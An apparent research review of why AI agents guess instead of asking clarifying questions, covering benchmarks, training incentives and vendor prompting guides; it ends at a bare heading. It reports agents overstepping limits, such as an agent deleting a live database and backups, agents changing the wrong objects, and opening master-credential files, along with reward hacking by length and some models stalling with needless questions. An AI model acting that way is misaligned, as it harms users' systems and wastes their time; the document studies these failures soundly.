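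The agents were much worse at judging when they needed to ask. If the instructions simply allowed a question, most agents also asked about tasks that were already clear. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so every time, and a model that classified its questions put most of them down to matters of style. When the instructions said to ask only if the task couldn't be solved otherwise, and warned of a penalty for needless questions, these were the results:

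| | Asked when the target was unclear | Asked when the metric was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 51% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 0% |

Under this stricter instruction, each of the five models asked about at most 8% of clear tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about none, so it could tell clear tasks from unclear ones fairly well. The general conclusion that agents don't know when to ask is too strong for that model. Switching from the looser wording to the stricter one took GPT-5.4 from asking about every missing metric to asking about none.

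### Committing before the task is clear

In the data-science tests, an agent's final score depends on both how well it understands the request and how well it does the work. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) measures understanding separately. The researchers hide a fully specified task, such as buying one particular toy excavator, from the assistant. A language model playing the user knows the task but opens with a vaguer request, which in the vaguest version is only "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can then talk to the user for up to 15 turns. It commits by declaring itself ready to start, which ends the conversation.

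After every turn, the researchers ask the assistant in a separate conversation to rank 15 candidate tasks, the true task and 14 similar ones. For shopping, the similar tasks are products from the same Amazon search. For professional and coding work, a language model writes them by altering the true task. The assistant counts as recovering the task if it ranks the true one first when it commits, which would happen 6.7% of the time by chance.

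The title refers to a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. At turn t, the state of the world is (x*, iₜ, hₜ), where x* is the true task, iₜ is how far the user has spelled out their goal, and hₜ is the conversation so far. The assistant sees only hₜ, so it can learn about x* only by talking to the user.

Besides counting first places, the researchers calculated a reward:

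reward = 1.5r − 0.02T, where r = 1 − (rank − 1)/14

Here T is the turn at which the assistant commits, and r is 1 if the true task comes first in its ranking and 0 if it comes last. Moving the true task up one place adds about 0.107 to the score, while each extra turn subtracts 0.02. A question that improves the ranking by one place offsets the penalty for about five turns, so useful questions can still raise the score even though the scoring penalises pointless talk.

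On the vaguest requests, the 14 models recovered the true task an average of 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding. The best result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 61% on coding. Lack of skill can't explain the low shopping average, because all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on shopping tasks with the full specification.

Each model tended to commit at a similar point in all three kinds of work. GPT-5.4 committed after 1.2 to 2.4 turns on average, the Claude and Gemini models after 3.7 to 5.9, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, after 6.4 to 8.5. Longer conversations did not guarantee better results. On the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-9B talked for several times as long as GPT-5.4, but it recovered only 16% of them, compared with GPT-5.4's 13%, and ranked the true product lower on average.

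Dai and colleagues switched the models' reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available. Many products let a model reason before it replies, and it might then commit later or ask better questions. Reasoning had mixed effects on asking in the chat studies, so it is hard to say how much it would change these results.

People did better than the models in a smaller test. Fifty people recruited online took the assistant's place, each helping a simulated user who wanted one of five products. They identified the right product 48% of the time. On the same products, the best model (GLM-5.1) scored 37% and the median model about 25%. The user's opening requests were more concrete in this test, so the 48% isn't comparable to the 22–32% for the vaguest requests. With only 50 sessions, the lead over GLM-5.1 could be chance, but the lead over the median model is less likely to be.

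The researchers then gave the models the human assistants' conversations and asked them to pick the product. The median model's success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%, slightly above the human assistants' own rate. The models could evidently draw the right conclusion from a good conversation, but had not obtained the information they needed in their own conversations. This result comes from only five products and from conversations with a simulated user.

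Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping tasks in two ways, and both helped somewhat. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, raised its recovery rate on vague requests from 15.2% to 19.6%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 23.6%. Training had a larger effect on misplaced confidence. The model was both wrong and relatively confident in 53% of conversations before training, 31% after supervised fine-tuning and 19% after reinforcement learning.

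Both trained versions also committed slightly earlier than the original, so their improvement did not come from asking for longer. On the five products used in the human comparison, the better version still reached only 27.5%. The researchers trained one small model on one kind of task, so larger models might gain more or less.

### When the guess changes something real

A misread shopping request does no damage if the user sees the product before paying, but an agent with access to a company's systems can delete data. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It deleted the company's live database along with backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it.

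Ji and colleagues built 69 routine jobs of this kind, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and ran them in isolated containers. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without asking for approval. A program then compared the system before and after each run.

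Instructions that left unclear which object they meant caused by far the most trouble. When the instruction identified a single object, agents changed something they shouldn't have in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects, they did so in 75.1%. The potential for damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or live ones.

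The study's headline figure is that agents overstepped, by changing the wrong object or doing more than necessary, in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they took action. Across all runs, the rate was 27.0–46.3%. The researchers made the instructions vague on purpose and switched off human approval, so neither range estimates how often agents overstep at work.

An agent can also finish a job correctly and still do something the user would have forbidden. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents 48 tasks, each in one fully specified version and six underspecified ones. In the underspecified versions, the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. The study checked separately whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had respected the original constraints.

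With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of tasks and almost always respected the constraints. When the goal was missing, they completed only 13.8%. When the constraints were missing, they still completed 77.5%, but none of those runs respected the missing constraints. This is partly a result of the test's design, since an agent can't follow a rule that nobody has mentioned. But some of the forbidden actions should have prompted caution even without a stated rule. In all three runs of one configuration, agents asked to create a storage area opened a file containing the account's master credentials.

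The finished work may not show this. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on web access logs twelve times under two harnesses, six times with clear constraints and six with ambiguous ones. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, but the agent had broken the rules in five of the runs. In one of those, it had opened a file of secret security material that it didn't need.

### The model's share and the harness's

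Whether an agent asks before acting depends on both its model and its harness. Ji and colleagues ran three models under the same open harness, OpenCode, so the differences in how often they asked come from the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended 38.3% of its runs with a question, Codex-5.1-mini 10.5% and DeepSeek V4 1.7%. Moving Codex-5.1-mini to Codex, OpenAI's own harness, raised its rate to 31.8%. Moving Claude Haiku 4.5 to Anthropic's Claude Code raised its rate less, to 44.5%.

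Ji and colleagues suggest that the rate tripled because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user a question, but they did not test this, for example by adding such a tool to OpenCode. Asking more did not make Codex-5.1-mini safer overall. It overstepped in 32.6% of runs under Codex and 32.2% under OpenCode, and it did exactly the right thing less often under Codex (15.5% against 25.3%). Few of the extra questions seem to have come in runs that would otherwise have gone wrong.

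Huang and colleagues tested more combinations, pairing each of five models with each of four harnesses. The table gives the share of runs on underspecified tasks in which the agent asked the user for information or permission:

| | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
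| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked about sixteen times as often under NullClaw as under OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked nearly twice as often under OpenClaw as under NullClaw, so no harness makes every model ask more often. Across the whole table, asking varies more between harnesses than between models, but this is almost entirely due to NullClaw. Without it, asking varies more between models. It is safest to treat a rate of asking as specific to one pairing of model and harness, because a figure from one harness may be badly wrong for another.

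In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9% when the constraints were missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the experiment, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from the fully specified version of the task. They estimated that with answers, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

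This fits the pattern in the other experiments. With the stricter instruction in *Ambig-DS*, every model asked about an unclear target more often than about a missing metric. Ji and colleagues' agents asked more as the object became less clear, but they didn't ask more consistently when a mistake could do more damage. Agents seem to ask mainly when they can't see how to proceed or when they see several candidates. A missing rule or metric creates neither situation, so they carry on working. These gaps also leave the fewest traces in the finished product.

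### What to ask, and how early

Many questions aren't worth the user's time because the agent could find the answer itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this in software repair, using 500 reports of real software problems. GPT-4o shortened the reports, removing details such as error messages and code snippets. Agents tried to fix each problem from the short version, either alone or with access to a simulated user who had the full report.

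The models almost never asked anything unless the instructions told them to. When the researchers required interaction, the agents solved up to 74% more problems than when working alone. Some of the gain came because the simulated user knew which files needed changing as well as the missing details. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of problems when it got the file locations and 38% when it didn't, although it rarely asked for them.

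Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find, such as how the program was supposed to behave. They asked roughly four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder asked questions straight away, roughly six per problem, including some about details it could have looked up. It sometimes searched for a file even after being told where it was.

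When the researchers made questions optional and mixed short reports with full ones, the models differed widely. With strong encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time about whether a report needed a question. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every report, including the clear ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

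Exploring before asking causes problems if the agent starts building on what it finds. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) recorded when shopping agents asked their first question. Each of its 662 tasks split the shopper's requirements between the opening request, a stored profile and answers that the shopper would give only if asked. The agents had instructions to consult all three. GPT-5.4 asked in every task, on average 6% of the way through its work. Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 asked in only 10–20% of tasks and, when they did, typically about halfway through.

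Early questions gave surprisingly little advantage. GPT-5.4 met 70.9% of the requirements that the shopper would reveal only if asked, and Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.6%. But Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a fully suitable product more often, in 57.1% of tasks against 47.0% for GPT-5.4. It searched far more thoroughly, and a product that fits the known requirements will often satisfy a hidden one too. In one task, the hidden requirement was a rating of at least 3.5 stars, which many products would meet. Guessing works better when the hidden preference is common, but an agent can't know in advance whether it is.

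GPT-5.4 asked almost at once in Du and colleagues' study but barely asked in Dai and colleagues' study, where it committed within about two turns. Du and colleagues had told it to ask and let it reason at a medium level, while Dai and colleagues had reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The two studies also used different tasks, so they can't show which difference mattered most. Because the model's behaviour varied so much between the two set-ups, neither result describes how it behaves in general.

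## What in training favours answering over asking?

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check most clearly favours answering, because a clarifying question usually earns the same score as a wrong answer. Researchers have found that this training makes models less likely to respond that a problem can't be solved. Instruction tuning and preference optimisation probably also favour answering, but there is less evidence for this, and some of it conflicts. Modest changes to the training examples or the scoring can reverse the effect, which may be why some newer models ask more questions than their predecessors.

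### Examples that go straight to the answer

A model trained on examples in which nearly every request gets a complete answer should learn to respond to requests with answers. In *Grounding Gaps*, Shaikh and colleagues searched UltraChat, an instruction-tuning dataset, for questions of any kind in the assistant's replies. They found questions in only 11.83% of samples, and only some of those can be clarifying questions.

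It is harder to show that such examples make a model ask less. Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat and saved ten versions at regular intervals. They gave each version the history of recorded emotional-support conversations and had it write the supporter's next turn. They then measured how closely its use of grounding acts matched the human supporter's at the same points, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Further instruction tuning had no detectable effect on agreement, which stayed below 0.3 for every version, compared with about 0.38 between two people.

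Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, did find a harmful effect, using a different measure. They gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. They count a model as abstaining if it says it doesn't know, asks for the missing detail or gives answers for several readings of the question.

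Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Instruction tuning and preference optimisation made the models abstain more on most kinds of question. But on questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, abstention dropped sharply during instruction tuning. They suggest that the training examples included few such questions, but they didn't test the idea by adding more.

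*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) comes close to such a test. It began with two instruction-tuned models, from the LLaMA and Qwen families, that answered nearly every ambiguous question directly. After further training on conversations that included clarifying questions, both models chose correctly between asking and answering over 10 percentage points more often, with most of the gain on ambiguous questions. Instruction tuning therefore has no built-in bias against asking, and any bias comes from the examples that developers choose. The models still often gave wrong final answers to ambiguous questions, partly because a model could ask at the right moment but about the wrong thing.

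### A judge who sees one turn

To fit the reward model used in preference optimisation, the developer minimises this loss over many pairs of responses:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. If a judge chose a guess over a clarifying question, training can reduce the loss on that pair only by raising the guess's score relative to the question's. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and applies the same loss to the language model itself. In place of r, it uses a measure of how much more likely the model has become to write the response since this stage of training began.

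The loss depends on what happens later in the conversation only if the judge took that into account, which isn't possible in the usual arrangement. Suppose a judge reads "What's going on with sales in the north?" and has to choose between a chart headed "Northern sales down 10%" and the question "Do you mean units or revenue?" The judge can check at once that the chart is relevant, clear and correctly calculated. But the question's value depends on the answer it would lead to, which the judge never sees. The judge may not have written the request either, and so may have no intended meaning to compare the chart with.

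In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest this as a reason why models guess, but they call it speculation and did not observe human judges making such choices. Shaikh and colleagues found some indirect support in UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-generated preferences, where questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones. But this count includes every sort of question, so it doesn't show that responses were rejected for asking clarifying questions.

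Shaikh and colleagues then trained their Mistral model on UltraFeedback with DPO. The more they trained it, the less its use of all three grounding acts agreed with the human supporters'. The correlations between training time and agreement ranged from −0.70 to −0.89. Their summary is that preference optimisation erodes grounding, but the rates of each act are less clear-cut:

| | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
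|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral after instruction tuning | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

Follow-ups became rarer and acknowledgements more common. Clarifications did not become rarer, but there were so few before and after that the difference means little. The experiment shows that the model became worse at using grounding acts where a person would.

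The preferences in this experiment came from AI, but the researchers saw a similar pattern in Llama 7B models that others had trained on human preferences. After DPO, the rate of grounding acts fell by 12.1% on average and agreement with people fell by 42.5%. After PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, they fell by 7.0% and 39.0%. These models all date from 2023 or early 2024, and developers have since changed their data and methods.

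### Labels that wait for the user's answer

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose double-turn labelling, in which each judge answers the model's clarifying question, sees the resulting reply, and only then says whether it met their need. The label goes to the opening response that satisfied the most judges.

Suppose ten managers ask an assistant the same question about northern sales. Five mean units and five mean revenue, and the assistant can calculate either correctly. A direct answer in units satisfies five of them. Asking "units or revenue?" and then giving each manager the right figure satisfies all ten, so the question is labelled as the better response. If all ten had meant revenue and the assistant had guessed revenue, answering and asking would both have satisfied everyone. Zhang and colleagues prefer the direct answer in such ties, to discourage needless questions.

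The tie rule is the only allowance for the user's time. If nine managers meant revenue and one meant units, a direct answer in revenue would satisfy nine of them, while a clarifying question would satisfy all ten. The label would therefore favour the question, even though nine managers would have to answer it for the benefit of one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on short factual questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, and AmbigQA. Several annotators had already answered each question, and their answers often differed because they had read the question differently. The researchers treated each distinct answer as a simulated user who wanted that answer. In training, a language model wrote each simulated user's reply to the clarifying question, and a second model used the reply to produce a final answer. A clarifying question ranked higher when more simulated users got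 the answer they wanted.

For comparison, the researchers ranked the same candidate questions with Starling, a reward model that its developers had trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. They scored each system by F1, which here measures how well its set of answers matches the set that the users wanted, from 0 to 100:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
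| Always asks, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn labels beat single-turn ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points, summarised in the paper as 4–5%. Both systems asked a question every time, so the gain came from better questions rather than more frequent ones. This shows that single-turn judgements are a poor guide to which question is useful, but not that they teach a model to stop asking.

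The last row bears more directly on that. Before training on double-turn labels, the Llama 2 system that could choose between asking and answering asked about 12% of the time, and afterwards it asked 56% of the time. The Llama 3 and Gemma systems went from around 40% to around 60%. A change in labelling can therefore make a model ask much more. But the Llama 2 system was barely better than chance at asking about questions people had marked as ambiguous (53.7% against 52.1%). It was somewhat better at recognising when its own direct answer was enough.

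Asking also helped on questions with only one meaning, where the Llama 2 score rose from 25.4 with direct answers to 38.3 with double-turn questions. That gain can't come from resolving an ambiguity. It is probably because the simulated user knew the right answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities. A real user who wants to know a fact can give fewer hints, so real users may see smaller gains than those in the table.

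### Do judges still reward length?

A preference for long replies would discourage questions, which are usually short, and encourage unrequested plans and checklists. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes length as the feature models most commonly exploit. Judges tend to rate longer responses higher, perhaps because length looks like thoroughness. The reward model learns this pattern, and the language model can then raise its score by writing longer responses that are no more helpful. According to the survey, responses grow longer as training goes on.

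More recent measurements suggest a weaker and less uniform preference for longer responses. *PIKA* (2025) had a reward model choose among five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The longest candidate won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores.

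*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models now lean the other way. It tested them on school mathematics problems, using a language model to rewrite solutions at two to three times their length without changing the answer. The table gives the share of cases in which each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one:

| | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
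|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model was far more accurate when the correct solution was the long one, while the four newer models were more accurate when it was short. Mathematics may be a special case, since padding adds little to a solution, whereas a person asking for advice might welcome extra detail. But a reward model that favours concise answers won't necessarily favour questions. A judge comparing "Revenue rose 8%" with "Do you mean units or revenue?" may still choose the first because it contains an answer.

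### When a question scores zero

Suppose that, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and there is no user to reply. A guess that passes with probability p has an expected score of p. A clarifying question can't pass, so it earns 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than asking whenever p is above zero.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. For example, of eight attempts at an ambiguous task, two might guess correctly, five might guess wrongly and one might ask what the user meant. If correct guesses score 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.25. The correct guesses are then 0.75 above average, while the question is 0.25 below, the same as the wrong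 guesses. If all eight attempts had scored 0, all would have been average and the model would have learned nothing from the scores. This scoring therefore discourages asking only on tasks where guessing sometimes works, such as ambiguous requests with a popular reading.

The result changes if the developer gives a good question a reward, r, because asking is then better when p is less than r. With two equally likely readings and perfect execution, p is 0.5, so a model should still guess if r is 0.3 but should ask if r is 0.7. If a simulated user answers the question and the model then always passes, r is 1 minus any penalty the developer sets for asking. With a penalty of 0.1, the model should ask unless p is at least 0.9.

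Some published training runs use the harsher rule. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model sorted replies to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Correct replies scored 1 and all others scored 0. A clarifying question would presumably have counted as not attempted and scored 0.

The same arithmetic applies to the tests that developers use to compare finished models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mostly OpenAI researchers, prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model maximising its score under pass-or-fail marking should never abstain, however uncertain it is. They checked ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide could still rate "I don't know" below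 a fair answer containing errors. They also note that pass-or-fail marking gives no credit for asking for clarification.

Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. Guessing between two equally likely readings would have an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so answering "I don't know", which scores zero, would be better.

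The proof concerns what would maximise a score. It can't show how strongly benchmark scores shape real models, because developers also train for other goals. Most benchmark questions are meant to have one clear reading, so a model loses little on them by never asking for clarification. That habit may carry over to requests that do need clarification.

### Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning

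Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, provide the best evidence that it does carry over, because they tested the same models before and after training. They trained four small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Both times, they gave the models unanswerable problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. All four models declined less often on all three sets of unanswerable problems after training.

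One of their examples adapts a problem in which someone writes consecutive integers starting from 1 on a blackboard and then erases one. The problem gives the average of those left. The researchers removed the starting point, so many answers became possible. A model with the standard training filled the gap by assuming there had been 18 integers, and answered 37.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for responding "I don't know" to those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and Llama 3.1 8B went from declining almost none to 79%. The smallest model barely changed, declining 4%, and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. The training also carried over to factual questions, although every unanswerable training problem was mathematical. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's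 accuracy on the answerable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, fell modestly, from 90% to 85%.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect in Tülu 3, which abstained less after the training stage with verifiable rewards. They also found, in a better-known result, that models tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, were tuned on reasoning written by another model. A model may learn to abstain less just by imitating a reasoning model that seldom abstains.

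When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of problems and less often on another. Its reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain. This fits the scoring argument, since a program that marks only the final answer doesn't reward a model for expressing its doubts there.

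Training may also distort the confidence a model would rely on when deciding whether to ask. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, counting wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token. The post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as the base models. For Mistral 7B, the count rose from 97 to 1,366. The chat format explained part of the increase, but the three post-trained models tested without it still made 4 to 14 times as many as their base versions.

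The study concerns facts, not ambiguous requests, and nobody has shown that models are similarly overconfident about what a user meant. If they are, rewarding them for asking would only partly help. A model that should ask when its confidence is below 70% won't ask if it is 95% confident in an interpretation that has only an even chance of being right.

### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

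Song and colleagues rewarded a bare "I don't know", which gives the user little to work with. Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, added a reward for identifying the missing information. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 4,600 worked examples. They then used GRPO on a mixture of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable problems, with these rewards:

| | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
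|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the wrong gap or none | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right gap | −1 | 1 |

A second model compared the stated gap with a reference. The model also earned a point for correct formatting, whichever way it responded.

Suppose a model gives a problem probability u of being unanswerable. Suppose also that it would solve the problem 60% of the time if it is answerable, and correctly name what is missing 80% of the time if it is not. Answering then earns 0.6(1 − u) on average. Abstaining earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 on average if the problem is unanswerable and −1 if it is answerable, or 0.86u − (1 − u) overall. Abstaining is therefore better only when u is above about 65%. Without the penalty for abstaining on an answerable problem, the threshold would be about 41%.

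The experiment moved in the direction this predicts. When Zhai and colleagues removed the penalty, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions in their test, up from 68.1%, but it also declined 36.2% of the answerable ones, up from 20.4%. The main results were these:

| | Correct on answerable questions | Wrongly declined | Correctly declined | Declined and named the right gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
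| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The worked examples produced most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added to it. The specific reward for naming the gap contributed less than one might expect from the design. Without it, the model still named the right gap for 50.2% of unanswerable questions.

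Zhai and colleagues taught a model when to decline a question, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. They conclude that the method preserves performance on these questions, which is true relative to the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so learning when to decline reduced the gain by about ten points. A developer who cares mainly about benchmark scores would have a reason to leave unanswerable questions out of training.

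Abstain-R1 also does not teach a model to clarify what a user means. Zhai and colleagues deliberately excluded requests whose meaning is unclear, and kept to questions that are clear but lack necessary information. The method would cover "What is our profit in the north?", asked about a file with no costs, but not "What's going on with sales?" No user replies during training, so the model never learns to use the answer to a clarifying question.

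### Why some newer models ask more

Some newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on Sturgeon and colleagues' test, asked more questions even as developers came to rely on reinforcement learning, which suggests that it does not always suppress them. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) found that when models had to decide from a conversation alone whether a query needed clarification, OpenAI's GPT-4o asked too rarely and its much newer GPT-5.6 Sol asked too often.

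Reasoning models also do not consistently ask less than others. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scored models on whole conversations, rewarding success and penalising extra turns. GPT-4.1, which has no explicit reasoning mode, came closer to the best possible policy than any other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, often succeeded but took so many turns that its overall reward was strongly negative, whereas the scoring argument predicts that it would take too few.

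These comparisons count against the simple account that more reinforcement learning means fewer questions, but not against the arithmetic, which depends on what the reward includes. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested this in shopping conversations where the assistant had to work out which item the user meant. The researchers first taught a model to ask questions, then trained it with GRPO under a reward that allowed for useful questions. The model kept asking in every run, but in one run it stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations, even though some users' requests needed more than one.

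Newer commercial models ask more, but their developers don't publish enough about training to show which change caused this. The developers may have added examples of good questions, rewarded questions directly, or trained on conversations with simulated users, each of which has worked in small open models. Greater general ability could also have helped, because a more capable model can more easily identify what is missing from a task.

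## What do developers tell their models to do?

Documents from OpenAI and Anthropic show that acting by default is partly a product choice. Both companies publish prompting guides for businesses that build on their models, with sample instructions to paste into a system prompt. Some samples tell the model to guess rather than ask, and others tell it to ask or hold back. OpenAI's advice has changed direction twice since August 2025.

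A sample instruction shows the behaviour a company expects some customers to want, but not how many products use it. The instruction may also contradict the model's default behaviour, since a developer has little reason to ask for what a model already does.

### OpenAI's changing advice

OpenAI's August 2025 guide to GPT-5 describes a model's "agentic eagerness" as its balance between taking the initiative and waiting for guidance. For developers who want more initiative, the guide suggests telling the model never to hand a task back because of uncertainty. The model should not ask the user to confirm or clarify assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". It should choose the most reasonable assumption, carry on, and document it when finished.

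Under this instruction, the manager who asked about northern sales would receive a chart and a note that the assistant had counted units. The note is better than an unstated assumption, but it helps only if the manager reads it and objects.

The same guide advises developers to make the model check with the user more readily before a payment than before a product search, and before deleting a file than before searching one. Like Anthropic's sample prompt for cautious agents, this advice ranks actions by the damage they could do and doesn't help when the user's question is unclear. Another sample prompt has the model restate the user's goal and outline a plan before it uses any tool. A manager who saw "I'll compare units sold" could correct the plan, but would have to be watching at the time, because the model doesn't wait for a reply.

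Four months later, Singh and Okcular (2025), in *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, gave OpenAI's customers a sample that did call for questions. They wanted to stop the model from answering ambiguous queries with false confidence. However, the guide treats unclear requests differently in different products:

| Sample written for | What the model should do when a request is unclear |
|---|---|
| General use | Point out the ambiguity, then ask one to three questions or set out two or three readings with labelled assumptions |
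| Interface design | Choose the simplest valid reading and add nothing extra |
| Web research | Ask nothing and cover every plausible reading |

The web-research approach would protect the manager from a silent guess by covering both units and revenue, but the reply would be longer. In a longer sample for research agents, Singh and Okcular ask for a full answer to each likely reading. They also tell the agent to go "one step further" and add useful related material after answering the question. So a developer has requested some of the over-response, even though the user hasn't.

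OpenAI's advice changed again with GPT-6. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions. It presents this as better collaboration, in which Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. But it warns that Astra may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and keep going.

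The guide supplies text for developers who want the model to keep going rather than ask, telling it to "bias towards action". The model should infer what the user wants from the instructions and the earlier conversation, and continue unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. OpenAI says the model now asks more than its predecessors, but developers can use this text to make it ask less. A test of Astra without a system prompt could find that it asks often, while people using a product with this text would rarely see a question.

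Astra sometimes pauses for reasons unrelated to what the user meant. OpenAI warns that the model can stop early if the instruction files a developer has given it contain unclear or conflicting guidance. OpenAI suggests having the model name the file and quote the line that caused the pause.

### Approval after the work

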